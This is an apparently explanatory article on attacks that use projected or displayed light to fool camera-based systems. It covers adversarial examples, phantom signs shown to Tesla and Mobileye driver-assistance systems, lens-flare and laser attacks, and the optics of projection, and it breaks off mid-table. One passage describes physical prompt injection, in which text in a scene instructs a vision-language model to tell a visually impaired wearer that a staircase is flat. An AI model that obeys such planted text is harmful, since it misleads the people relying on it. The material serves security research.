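# Projected and displayed adversarial images: how they work, how they are adjusted to moving scenes, and the gap between digital and physical attacks

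## Background: adversarial examples, cameras and projectors

Projected and displayed adversarial images are images that cause a camera-based recognition system to make a mistake. An attacker projects the image onto a surface such as a road sign, a wall or the back of a car, or shows it on a screen, and the system's camera records it along with the rest of the scene. These attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs altered to make a trained model fail. Work on fooling image recognition with computed changes began with edited image files, moved on to printed patches and stickers, and later came to projected light. Projector and screen attacks take most of their methods from the earlier work and share many of its weaknesses.

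### Adversarial examples

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function *f* that takes those numbers and returns one label. Let *x* be an image that the classifier labels correctly, and let *d* be a set of small changes to its pixel values, which researchers call the perturbation. The altered image *x* + *d* is an adversarial example if

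*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with the size of *d* no greater than a limit ε.

The limit keeps the change small, often by capping how much any pixel value can shift. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it requires *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t* for a label *t* that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, the model might have to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

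The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a chosen label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. Random noise is much less effective. When they added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labelled 51% correctly. Computed changes less than a tenth as large reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to zero.

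How an attacker finds *d* depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's structure and internal parameters, and can therefore calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards an error. The quickest method changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction in a single step. Slower methods repeat the calculation over many small steps and produce subtler perturbations. With black-box access, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, but can send it many images and study its answers, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model. A perturbation computed this way quite often works on the target model too. Szegedy's group had already found that networks with different designs, or different training images, share many of the same errors. An attacker targeting a commercial car, whose software is closed,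 would realistically have only black-box access.

### Changing the scene instead of the file

An attacker with access to the image file can set every pixel, but one at the roadside cannot, because the pixel values are produced inside the victim's camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, describing a physical attacker as someone who controls the system's surroundings but not its sensors or data. The perturbation therefore has to reach the camera as paint, paper or light.

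An attacker has much less control over a physical scene than over a digital image. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main limits. Distance and angle change from frame to frame as a car approaches a sign. The attacker cannot alter the background, such as the sky. Changes too faint for the camera's sensor to register are lost, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour that an optimiser might produce.

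Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran the first systematic test of whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when viewed through a camera. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor light, and gave the photographs to the classifier. With a one-step method that changed each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the classifier labelled 36% of the adversarial images correctly, both as files and as photographs, against 80% for photographs of unaltered images. A many-step method that made subtler changes cut accuracy to 1% on the files but only to 60% on the photographs.

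Adversarial examples can also work better when printed and photographed than as digital files. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the print-and-photograph procedure, but computed its perturbations from the model's outputs on the photographed printouts. The resulting images often reduced accuracy on photographs to zero but performed poorly as files. An adversarial example is suited to the path by which it reaches the model, so a success rate measured on one path is weak evidence about the success rate on another.

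Kurakin's group held the phone roughly straight above the page, and examples of this kind tend to fail once the viewpoint shifts. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker writes down a range *T* of things that may happen to the image on its way to the model, such as rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light or camera noise, and then looks for the one perturbation that works best on average:

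choose *d* to maximise E[ log P(*y* | *t*(*x* + *d*)) ], with *t* drawn at random from *T*.

Here *t*(*x* + *d*) is the altered image after one random transformation, P(*y* | …) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's label *y*, and E is the average over many such transformations. The full version also subtracts a penalty for visible change.

Suppose a camera may photograph a sign from nearby, from far away or in dim light. With pattern A, the model assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from nearby and 0.05 in each of the other two conditions. With pattern B, the probabilities are 0.7 from nearby, 0.7 from far away and 0.6 in dim light. Pattern A is more effective in a close photograph, but its average log-probability over the three conditions is about −2.0, compared with about −0.4 for pattern B, so EOT selects B.

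Athalye's group used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle. Over 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59. Covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible perturbation. Eykholt's group objected that a *T* made up only of synthetic rotations and brightness changes may miss physical effects, and added real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles. EOT is still in use. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to driving systems whose models take images as input and generate written reasoning about them.

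Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, filmed it while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and tested a classifier on every tenth frame. The classifier returned the attackers' chosen label, a 45 mph speed limit, in 84.8% of those frames. This per-frame success rate, the share of video frames in which the model makes the error the attacker wants, has been the field's usual measure ever since. Eykholt's group counted only frames in which the classifier identified the clean sign correctly, so that mistakes the model would have made anyway were not counted as successes.

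Printed-patch results from before 2025 are a poor guide to present systems. Eykholt's group attacked classifiers they had built themselves and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. When they made the crop partly random, the rate of targeted errors on one classifier fell to about 70%. The published methods also worked poorly on commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested them on four car models from leading brands in the United States in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was under 7%, compared with an average of 52% reported in the original papers. One likely reason is that the cars' software kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, so a hiding attack had to succeed at every moment when the sign could have been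 detected.

Patches have improved since then, at least on digital images. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed one patch using two detection models and tested it on a third. On a standard set of photographs, the third model's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, was 56.9 with a plain grey patch and 32.1 with the computed one. They show example photographs for the printed version but give no success rate.

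### From camera frame to driving decision

A classifier labels a single picture, whereas a car's perception system uses a series of steps to identify the objects around the car, locate them, and estimate how fast they are moving.

The first stage is the detector, which takes a single frame and returns a list of candidates, each with a box around a region, a label and a confidence score. The list is long and repetitive, and one pedestrian may have several overlapping boxes.

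A confidence threshold then discards every candidate that scores below a set value. Engineers tune that value on test images, because a low threshold lets through false alarms and a high one discards real objects. An attacker can therefore hide a sign by lowering its score below the threshold, without reducing it to zero.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes. *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes how it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a fixed amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes on the same horse overlap enough and score 0.95 and 0.8, NMS keeps only the first. It can also delete the box for a real object that stands close to a higher-scoring one. *Ultralytics YOLO26*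 (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, but YOLO26 can train a separate output branch to give one box per object. An attack that exploits NMS may not work on such a model.

The detector processes each frame separately, and the tracker links detections across frames into objects with positions and speeds. In the common design, a Kalman filter predicts where each known object should appear next, the tracker matches new boxes to those predictions by overlap, and the filter corrects its estimate from the match. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that the tracker adds a new object only after the detector has found it in a run of frames, and removes an old one only after a longer run without a match. For a camera running at 30 frames per second, the settings they cite are 6 frames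 to add an object and 60 to remove it.

Because of these counters, an attack must succeed in many frames in a row, which is less likely than succeeding in any one frame. If an attack hides a car in 98% of frames and its failures are independent, the chance of hiding the car for 60 frames in a row is 0.98^60, or about 30%. Real failures cluster, so this figure is only a rough guide, but Jia and colleagues also concluded that an attack on detection alone would need a success rate above 98% to erase a tracked object. Making a false object appear takes 6 successful frames in a row, which an attack with a 70% success rate would achieve about 12% of the time under the same assumption. An object the tracker has never registered is also easier to hide than one it already tracks, since the attacker only has to prevent 6 detections in a row.

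However, the counters do not guarantee safety. Jia's group edited recorded driving video so that the detected box shifted sideways instead of vanishing. The tracker registered the shift as movement, and its estimate of the object's position drifted off course. This attack worked nearly every time with three altered frames, whereas erasing the box for three frames worked in at most 25% of cases.

The planner receives the tracked objects and works out a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and braking. For their simulations in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) combined a Kalman-filter tracker, the lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers. The car's movement in turn changes what its camera records. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) point out in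 *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* that a car that starts to swerve records different frames from the ones the attacker planned for, and that its controller will usually steer it back.

### Light as the carrier

Light appeals to attackers mainly because they can keep changing it, whereas a printed patch is fixed. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) class projector and laser attacks as a separate family from patches and painted textures. The attacker need not touch the object, but surrounding light weakens the effect. The family includes SLAP, a method for projecting computed perturbations onto road signs, and phantoms, which are recognisable pictures of real objects such as pedestrians.

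How badly surrounding light interferes is a matter of quantity, and two units describe it. The lumen measures the total visible light that a source gives off. The lux measures how much of it lands on a surface: one lux is one lumen per square metre. A projector's rating is in lumens, and the ambient light on a road sign is in lux. Everyday values span an enormous range:

| Setting | Approximate light on a surface |
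|---|---|
| Sunset | 400 lux |
| End of dusk, about half an hour later | 3 lux |
| Office | 300 to 500 lux |
| Daylight, out of direct sun | 10,000 to 25,000 lux |
| Direct sunlight | up to 100,000 lux |

A source that spreads 2,000 lumens evenly over one square metre adds 2,000 lux. That is four times the existing light in an office at 500 lux, fifty times the existing light during dusk at 40 lux, and 2% of the existing light in direct sun. Doubling the picture's width and height spreads the same light over four square metres, which quarters each ratio. Lumens and lux both weight colours by the sensitivity of the human eye. A camera sensor weights them differently, so two scenes with the same lux reading can produce different pixel values.

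## What counts as a projected or displayed adversarial image

Researchers have fooled vision models with projectors, television screens, lasers and panes of glass, and they use several names for these attacks. The attacks can be sorted by three differences. The first is where the attacker's light goes, which may be onto a surface in the scene, out of a screen, or into the camera's lens. The second is whether the model errs because the attacker computed a perturbation or because the image looks like a real object. The third is whether the image can change during the attack, even if the attacker only switches it on and off.

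An image belongs to the class if it reaches the camera as light the attacker controls, makes the system err in one of these ways, and can change during the attack. A printed sticker does not belong because it only reflects light already in the scene and stays the same until someone removes it.

*SPAA* (2020), a paper on inconspicuous projector attacks, uses a simpler division into digital, physical and projector-based attacks. A camera's picture depends on the scene, *s*, and the light falling on it, *l*. A physical attack changes *s* to *s* + δ, while a projector-based attack changes only the light, from *l* to *l* + δ. This division works well for a projector aimed at a road sign. It works badly for a screen, which is both an object in the scene and a source of light, and for light that enters the lens without touching anything in the scene.

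The route limits what the attacker can show. A surface mixes its own colour into the image, and *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) notes that most projections onto a stop sign come out reddish. A screen emits its own colours, and light sent into the lens is added to whatever the camera is already recording. On every route, the light has to carry an image. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) points out that earlier remote attacks on cameras did little more than blind them, which a system can easily detect.

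The cause of a model's error can be hard to establish. *Projecting Trouble* (2018) compared plain white light, a random square and a computed pattern, all projected onto objects in front of an image classifier. In many cases the white light disrupted the classifier as much as the other two. White light alone cut the mean score for the airplane class from 1.000 to 0.151. Plain light probably works much as glare does, and it contains neither a computed perturbation nor a picture of anything. An error under a projector is therefore weak evidence that the computed pattern caused it, unless plain light of similar brightness fails to cause the same error.

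An image that can change also lets the attacker pick a victim, because a projected perturbation can target a single vehicle and then disappear. A stop sign with an adversarial patch fails for every car that passes, which Lovisotto and colleagues compare to taking the sign down, and passengers would soon become suspicious.

### Phantoms

A phantom is a picture of an object, such as a pedestrian or a road sign, that an attacker projects or displays so that a system treats it as real. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or any computation against it. Most of the research comes from one group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. The group's first target was the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that drivers add to a car. The device issues warnings but does not steer or brake.

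In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device missed signs less than 16 cm across and detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. It detected signs regardless of colour, even in black and white, but detected nothing when the same content appeared in a triangle, a star or any of five other wrong shapes. The group made 20 drives in each hour of the day and found that the projected signs could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night. On a city street with a 30 km/h limit, a projected sign made the device display a limit of 90 km/h.

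*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) then added a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. (An ADAS is an advanced driver-assistance system.) Further details come from *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), a short account of the billboard test, and from the group's summary of its early results, reprinted in a blog post also titled *Phantom of the ADAS* (Paganini, 2020).

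| System | Phantom | How the group showed it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, HW 2.5 | Pedestrian | Projected onto the road | Braked from 18 to 14 mph |
| Tesla, HW 2.5 | Lane lines | Projected onto the road | Crossed the yellow line towards oncoming traffic |
| Tesla, HW 3 | Stop sign | Nine frames (500 milliseconds) of an advertisement on a 42-inch screen | Stopped in the middle of the road |
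| Mobileye 630 | Road sign | Projected | Gave the driver a false notification |
| Mobileye 630 | Road sign | Inserted into an advertisement on a screen | Gave the driver a false notification |

Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a *Wired* article, says the Tesla stopped for the phantom pedestrian, but the group reported that it slowed by 4 mph. The car came to a full stop in the billboard test. All of these tests were demonstrations on closed roads or a campus, so they show that the reactions can happen but not how often they would. The hardware is now old, and more recent evidence on vehicle behaviour comes from small-scale cars tested in 2026.

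The same article gives the two durations that people usually quote, 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) repeats them. The group's measurements support the Tesla figure. They flashed stop signs onto a white screen two metres in front of the car, using a projector that ran at 24 frames per second. Each of 24 videos used a different duration, from one frame to a full second, and started the sign at every possible point within the second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, which means ten frames or more. A ten-frame sign has only 15 possible starting points, so if each video ran once, the result at that duration is based on 15 appearances. The figure is the shortest duration at which the car detected every sign, and shorter flashes may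 sometimes work.

The 2019 tests had already found that 100-millisecond flashes were enough for the Mobileye and that shorter ones failed. The two results are compatible because, at 24 frames per second, two frames last 83 milliseconds and three last 125, so a test that used whole frames would have skipped 100. The two systems may differ because one waits longer than the other before accepting a detection. The tracker settings that Jia and colleagues cited, six frames at 30 frames per second, amount to 0.2 seconds, which is between the two systems' times.

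The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but those sensors had no pedestrian to detect. According to Nassi and colleagues, the car still treated the phantom as real. They suspect it follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which a camera detection is enough to make it brake. Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at Cruise, objected that the attack would fail on most truly autonomous cars because they also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Nassi replied that a car that ignores anything only its cameras detect will probably have some accidents.

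Miller's objection is much stronger for some phantoms than for others. If a pedestrian is projected onto the road, lidar would detect only flat tarmac. But a real stop sign is also a flat panel, and lidar cannot read what is on it. If a stop sign appears on a billboard, lidar correctly detects a flat panel at the side of the road, and the car still needs its camera to decide whether the panel is a traffic sign. The Ben-Gurion group did not test a car with lidar, so neither side has a measurement to settle the point. The group did train a camera-only phantom detector that weighs cues such as depth and surroundings.

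Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, define a phantom as any two-dimensional representation of an object that an attacker uses to deceive a driver-assistance system, so a phantom can be printed. They changed one winning number in a lottery advertisement from 35 to 30, printed the advertisement and fixed it to the back of a car. A Mobileye in the car behind displayed a 30 km/h limit. In another run it displayed 50, a number that was already in the original advertisement, so it might well have misread the unaltered version too. Although the device makes the same mistake with a printed image as with a projected or displayed one, the printed advertisement falls outside the class of projected and displayed images because the attacker supplies no light and cannot change the picture once it is on the road.

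### Whether a phantom is an adversarial example

There are reasons not to count phantoms as adversarial images. The original definition allows only a small change, *d*, whereas a phantom is a large one that anyone can see. The model's answer is also arguably right, since the attacker shows a picture of a pedestrian and the detector returns "pedestrian". The Ben-Gurion group says in a summary reprinted by Paganini that phantoms are not bugs and that using them takes no skill in adversarial machine learning. In their 2022 paper, Nassi and colleagues list "classical adversarial attacks" and phantom attacks separately.

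On the other hand, a car's detector is meant to detect whether someone is standing in the road, and a phantom makes it wrongly conclude that someone is. The group's summary attributes this error to training that never taught the models to tell real objects from fake ones. The group has taken both sides of the question, since it has also called split-second phantoms a new class of adversarial attack that exploits time, whereas earlier attacks exploited space.

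Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the task of listing the objects a picture shows from the task of listing the objects physically present in front of the car. On an ordinary drive the two lists nearly always match, so engineers can train a detector on the first task and use it for the second. With a phantom, the lists differ because the picture shows an object that isn't physically there. The detector correctly lists what the picture shows, but the planner brakes because it treats that list as the objects physically present.

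The missing size limit matters less for phantoms. Researchers limit *d* so that the correct answer stays the same. If an attacker could repaint a stop sign completely, a model that no longer called it a stop sign would be right. Projecting a pedestrian does not put a pedestrian in the road, so the correct answer to *h* stays the same however bright or large the picture is. Man and colleagues also drop the strict limit, but they do so because people do not usually look at the images inside the victim's camera.

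A 2019 result complicates the claim that the model simply recognises a picture. Nassi and colleagues projected speed limits that do not exist on real roads. The Mobileye read 69 as 60, 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, read both 180 and 190 as 110, and ignored 27, 43 and 200. When it displayed 80 for a projected 88, it misread the picture and also mistook it for a real sign. However, these signs were artificial tests, and the phantoms in the driving demonstrations all showed familiar objects.

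Phantoms therefore count as adversarial examples against the driving system, though usually not against the detector inside it. Engineers can make a detector less sensitive to computed perturbations, but a detector that recognises pedestrians better will, if anything, also recognise pictures of pedestrians better. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) similarly argue in *Ghost Attack* that higher-resolution sensors become more vulnerable to high-quality fakes unless they have suitable defences. This is a plausible inference from the phantom research, not a measured result. Success rates for phantoms and computed perturbations should not be averaged together, because they measure different weaknesses.

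### Hard cases

GhostImage uses lens flare to lay a picture over an object in a camera's view, such as a stop sign. When a bright source shines at a camera, a little of its light bounces between the glass elements of the lens and reaches the sensor as faint polygons, known as ghosts. A ghost usually appears in a different part of the image from the source, so the projector can stand to one side of the sign. Direct light would cover the sign only if the projector stood in front of it. A bulb produces ghosts of a single colour, but Man and colleagues found that a projector, which sends out many differently coloured beams, can put a small picture inside a ghost. The camera's automatic exposure makes the ghost stand out more, because it responds to the bright light by darkening the rest of the scene.

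The picture is very coarse, and the number of projector pixels that fit inside the ghost falls with the square of the distance. The group's best arrangement gave a 32 by 32 grid at one metre, which by the same formula would be 16 by 16 at two metres and 8 by 8 at four. Success rates reached 100% at short range and dropped sharply further away.

The reason the model errs does not determine where GhostImage belongs, because the attack works in both ways. In one version, the attacker shrinks a picture of a stop sign to fit the ghost, and a standard detector reports a stop sign where there is none. In the other, the attacker knows the classifier's internals and computes a pattern that makes it label one object as another. GhostImage belongs to the class only because the class includes light sent into the lens. The pattern never falls on the sign, and the projector does not need to be in the camera's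 view.

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that combines a printed patch with a laser. Many digital cameras read their sensors one row at a time, so a laser that pulses in step with the reading affects only some of the rows and leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. The group computed the patch and the stripe together, so that the patch is harmless alone but causes an error when the stripe is present. The attack succeeded in 91.9% of attempts on average at 50 metres, compared with 59% at 7 metres for TPatch, an earlier patch that an attacker triggers with sound waves aimed at the camera's image stabiliser. Much of L-HAWK's success came from a better model of how laser light scatters inside a lens. When the group took the scattering from real camera frames, the average success rate rose from 41.8% to 94.4%.

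L-HAWK uses an ordinary printed patch, but it qualifies because the attacker can change the image during the attack with a laser, choosing when to attack and which car to target. The patch does nothing while the laser is off. L-HAWK is best classed as a hybrid, and its range should not be assumed to apply to projectors, because a laser beam stays narrow over 50 metres while a projected picture spreads out and dims.

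The newest optical attack relies on a Victorian stage trick called Pepper's ghost, in which an angled sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it seems to stand among the actors. Fitzsimmons and Czajka placed a pane of glass between a camera and a face, and used it to reflect a second face from a tablet. If the glass reflects a fraction *R* of the light, the camera records

(1 − *R*) × original face + *R* × reflected face.

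They estimated *R* at about 9%, since a pane has two glass surfaces and their formula gives roughly 5% for each. At 9%, a display with a brightness of 1,000 nits (a nit is one candela per square metre) contributes 90 nits to the picture, while a face at 100 nits contributes 91. The two faces are then about equally bright, and the attacker can shift the balance by adjusting the display. Five open-source face matchers accepted the blended image as the reflected person, at rates that varied by matcher. The blend also evaded software that looks for merged faces and software that checks for a live person.

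Those results cannot show how the attack would fare against a working liveness checker, because the original faces were pictures on a laptop. A face on a screen is one of the tricks that liveness checkers are meant to detect, yet these checkers rejected fewer than 7% of the photographs of unaltered faces, so they were failing even without the glass. Fitzsimmons and Czajka treat those rejections as errors and cite the low rate as one reason that live subjects would not have changed their conclusions, but it is a reason to doubt the results.

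The reflected light enters the lens and the attacker can vary it at will, so the attack clearly meets those two conditions. Whether it counts as an adversarial image depends on why the model errs. The attacker computes no perturbation against the face matcher, which responds to a real person's features in the picture. A definition limited to computed perturbations would therefore exclude the attack, but one that accepts phantoms has to include it, because a reflected face is a picture that the system mistakes for a person.

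Text is the hardest case to classify. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words, and it may treat writing in the image as an instruction. Security researchers call this physical prompt injection. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visually impaired person who wears smart glasses and asks whether the way ahead is safe. A notice near a staircase contains an instruction to answer that the road is flat, and the model may repeat this to the wearer. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the attack that treats the text as an addition to the scene's meaning rather than a change to its pixels.

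An instruction shown on a screen counts as a displayed adversarial image by the same standard as a phantom, because the attacker's light leads the system as a whole to a false conclusion. The cause of the error is different, however. The model reads the words correctly but follows an instruction from someone who has no authority over it. The attacker doesn't need to compute a pixel pattern, and the text doesn't resemble a pedestrian or a sign. This kind of attack needs separate treatment from the other two because neither smoothing out pixel noise nor measuring depth would stop it.

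The published success rates, however, come from tests of printed text, not text on screens. Li's group allowed for an attacker who could "place or display" text, but for its physical tests it printed the text, photographed the scenes through smart glasses and tried 12 models. Distance mattered most. The most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, followed the text in 67% of cases at one metre and 29% at two and a half metres, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 26% to zero. Ling's group also designed its text for printing on everyday objects, and reported success rates of 80% to 98% in navigation tests with a camera on a ground vehicle. Its standard was looser, because it counted any answer containing the target word as a success, whereas Li's group, in its exit-direction test, required the model to give the wrong direction without attributing it to the text. Size had a similar effect to distance. In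 a simulated city, GPT-4o followed the text 92% of the time when the object carrying it filled 13% of the picture, and 8% of the time when the object filled 3%.

These tests don't show whether a large, bright screen would work better than paper at a distance or whether glare and reflections would make its text harder to read. One of Li's variants does come close to a displayed image. The group printed some instructions in fluorescent ink, which is visible only under ultraviolet light. An attacker with an ultraviolet lamp could switch such an instruction on and off, much as the laser does with L-HAWK's patch.

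## How projected light becomes camera pixels

Light from a projector passes through several steps before it becomes pixel values in a camera image, and each step changes or limits what the attacker can show. These steps are easiest to follow for one point on a surface and one colour channel, such as red.

The projector first turns a number *x*, from 0 for off to 1 for full output, into light. The fraction of full light it produces is close to *x*^γ, where γ is often about 2.2, so a setting of one half gives only about 22% of the full light. If *P* is the light that reaches the surface at full output, the projector contributes *P* · *x*^γ.

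Ambient light, *A*, lands on the same point, and the two amounts add up. The surface reflects a fraction *r* of the total. This fraction depends on the channel: red paint has a high *r* for red light and a low one for green and blue. The camera gathers the reflected light for a set time and amplifies the signal, which together multiply it by an exposure factor, *e*. It then applies a tone curve, which lifts the darker tones by raising the signal to the power 1/*c*, with *c* also often about 2.2. Finally, it clips the result, so that any value above 1 becomes 1. The pixel value, *I*, is therefore

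*I* = clip( [ *e* · *r* · (*A* + *P* · *x*^γ) ]^(1/*c*) ).

This is a simplified version. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) models the steps in much the same order, but also accounts for projector blur and surfaces that reflect light differently in different directions.

Clipping alone can make an attack fail. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) projected a computed pattern onto a metal stop sign, which made a classifier classify it as a speed limit of 60. The pattern was computed for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800 and still worked at settings from 200 to 1600. It failed at 3200, where many pixels had reached their maximum value. More light cannot raise those pixels any further, so differences between the brighter parts of the pattern are lost.

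The formula also assumes that the camera's pixel values have stabilised. Lovisotto and colleagues found that this took a few frames after a projection appeared, so a very brief image may not produce the predicted colours.

### Reachable colours

A projector can only add light, so a point on the surface looks darkest under ambient light alone (*A*) and brightest when the projector adds its full output (*P*). The colours between those limits, across all three channels, are the surface's reachable colours. Before the camera applies its tone curve, the ratio of the brightest value to the darkest is (*A* + *P*)/*A*. Reflectance and exposure cancel out, so a more sensitive camera does not improve the ratio.

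Lovisotto and colleagues measured roughly 800 lux of white projected light on the sign for SLAP, their attack on stop signs. The table applies the ratio to that figure at two of their indoor light levels and at 18,000 lux, their figure for a sunny day. The last column assumes a tone curve with *c* = 2.2 and an exposure that puts the brightest point at 250 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Ambient light | Brightest point ÷ darkest point | Pixel value of the darkest point |
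|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 99 |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 170 |
| 18,000 lux | 1.04 | 245 |

The attacker can change pixel values by about 150 levels in the dimmest of these scenes, but by only about five in the sunny one. Changes of five levels can fool a classifier when made directly in an image file, but in a filmed scene camera noise can obscure them. To restore the ratio of 7.7 on a sunny day, the projector would need to put 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times as much as it does now. Real ratios are slightly lower than these because most projectors emit some light when showing black.

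The camera's automatic exposure does not make the projection stand out more against ambient light. In brighter surroundings, the camera shortens its exposure, which prevents clipping but dims the projected and ambient light equally. For example, the camera that Lovisotto's group used to measure colours shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux.

A surface's own colour also limits the colours a projector can produce on it. Suppose that a sign's red paint reflects 60% of red light and 5% of blue, that ambient light supplies 120 units in each channel, and that the projector can add up to 800 units in each. To make the paint look blue, an attacker projects full blue and no red. The paint still reflects 72 units of red (60% of 120) and only 46 of blue (5% of 920), so it stays reddish. White lettering that reflects 80% of both would send back 96 units of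 red and 736 of blue, and would look strongly blue. These reflectances are invented, but in the SLAP measurements too, the white parts of the sign could take on blue tones, while the red parts could only take on different shades of red.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World (2025)* describes a test on six ceramic cups that differed only in colour. Projected patterns cut a detector's confidence by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, by 78% on the green one, by 46% on the orange one and by 45% on the blue one. The ratio of projected to ambient light was the same for every cup, but a dark or strongly coloured surface reflects little light in at least one colour channel, so the projection changes the image less.

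The same researchers projected patterns onto a miniature car and found no clear effect of ambient light between 100 and 400 lux. The median drop in detector confidence went from 12.7% to 8.9%, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the formula, because distance had a far larger effect and could have hidden a modest effect of light. The median drop was under 1% at 0.5 metres and 77% at 1.5 metres, beyond which the detector could not find the car even without a pattern.

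An attacker who needs dark areas as well as bright ones can light the whole object first. Gnanasambandam and colleagues started from a uniform grey projection, at 140 on the 0-to-255 scale for the stop sign, and computed increases and decreases from that level. The projector gives less light to the dark patches, but they cannot look darker than they do under ambient light alone, and the object is visibly lit throughout the attack. They concluded that their attack could not be made unnoticeable, because the pattern has to be strong enough to survive the optics.

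### Predicting the camera's picture

To compute a useful image, the attacker needs a projection model, a function that predicts what a camera will record when a given image is projected onto a given surface. To learn this function for SLAP, Lovisotto's group projected 27 plain colours onto the sign, one for each combination of three levels of red, green and blue, and recorded how each looked to a camera. They grouped the sign's pixels by original colour and averaged the recorded colours in each group. They then fitted a small neural network that predicts the recorded colour from the original and projected colours. They estimated its error at under 1% per channel.

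Gnanasambandam's group used an explicit radiometric model instead, meaning an equation whose terms stand for physical quantities. Their attack is called OPAD. For each point on the object, the camera records

*g* = *V* · *M*(*x*) + *b*.

Here *x* holds the three values sent to the projector, and *M* is the projector's response curve, applied to each channel separately. *V* is a three-by-three table of how much each projected colour contributes to each colour in the camera's picture. It combines the surface's reflectance with the camera's sensitivity and accounts for green projected light that also registers as red or blue. The last term, *b*, is what the camera records from background light. To find *V*, the group raised one projected channel at a time and measured how much all three camera channels changed. Fitting the whole model took six photographs.

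The equation also describes the reachable colours as a shape. All possible projector settings form a cube with sides of length 1. *M* rescales the cube into a box, *V* slants and squeezes the box, and *b* shifts it. The resulting solid is large for a surface that responds well to light. For a saturated red or shiny surface, it is nearly flat, and most of the colours an attacker might want lie outside it.

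OPAD uses this shape at every step of the computation. An ordinary attack method computes new colours for the camera's picture. OPAD then runs the model in reverse to find the projector settings that would produce them, changes any setting below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, and runs the model forwards to find the colours that are possible. When the researchers left this correction out of an attack on a cardigan, the method computed colours that the projector could not produce there.

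The two models suit different surfaces. SLAP applies the same mapping to every pixel of the same original colour, which is reasonable for a flat sign with two colours. OPAD has a separate *V* and *b* for every pixel, so it can handle texture and uneven lighting. SLAP fits its model to finished camera pixels, so the model includes the effects of the tone curve and any clipping. OPAD's equation includes neither, so it holds only while the camera responds roughly in proportion to the light. Each model describes one surface under one level of ambient light.

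Some direct evidence suggests that the quality of the model matters. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake a book for each of 15 other objects. OPAD succeeded for 10 of them, including all 3 for which an earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole picture succeeded. The test covered one book and one network, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other objects.

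Even with a good model, results varied greatly by object. The group made 64 targeted attacks, 16 on each of four objects:

| Object | Successful attacks out of 16 |
|---|---|
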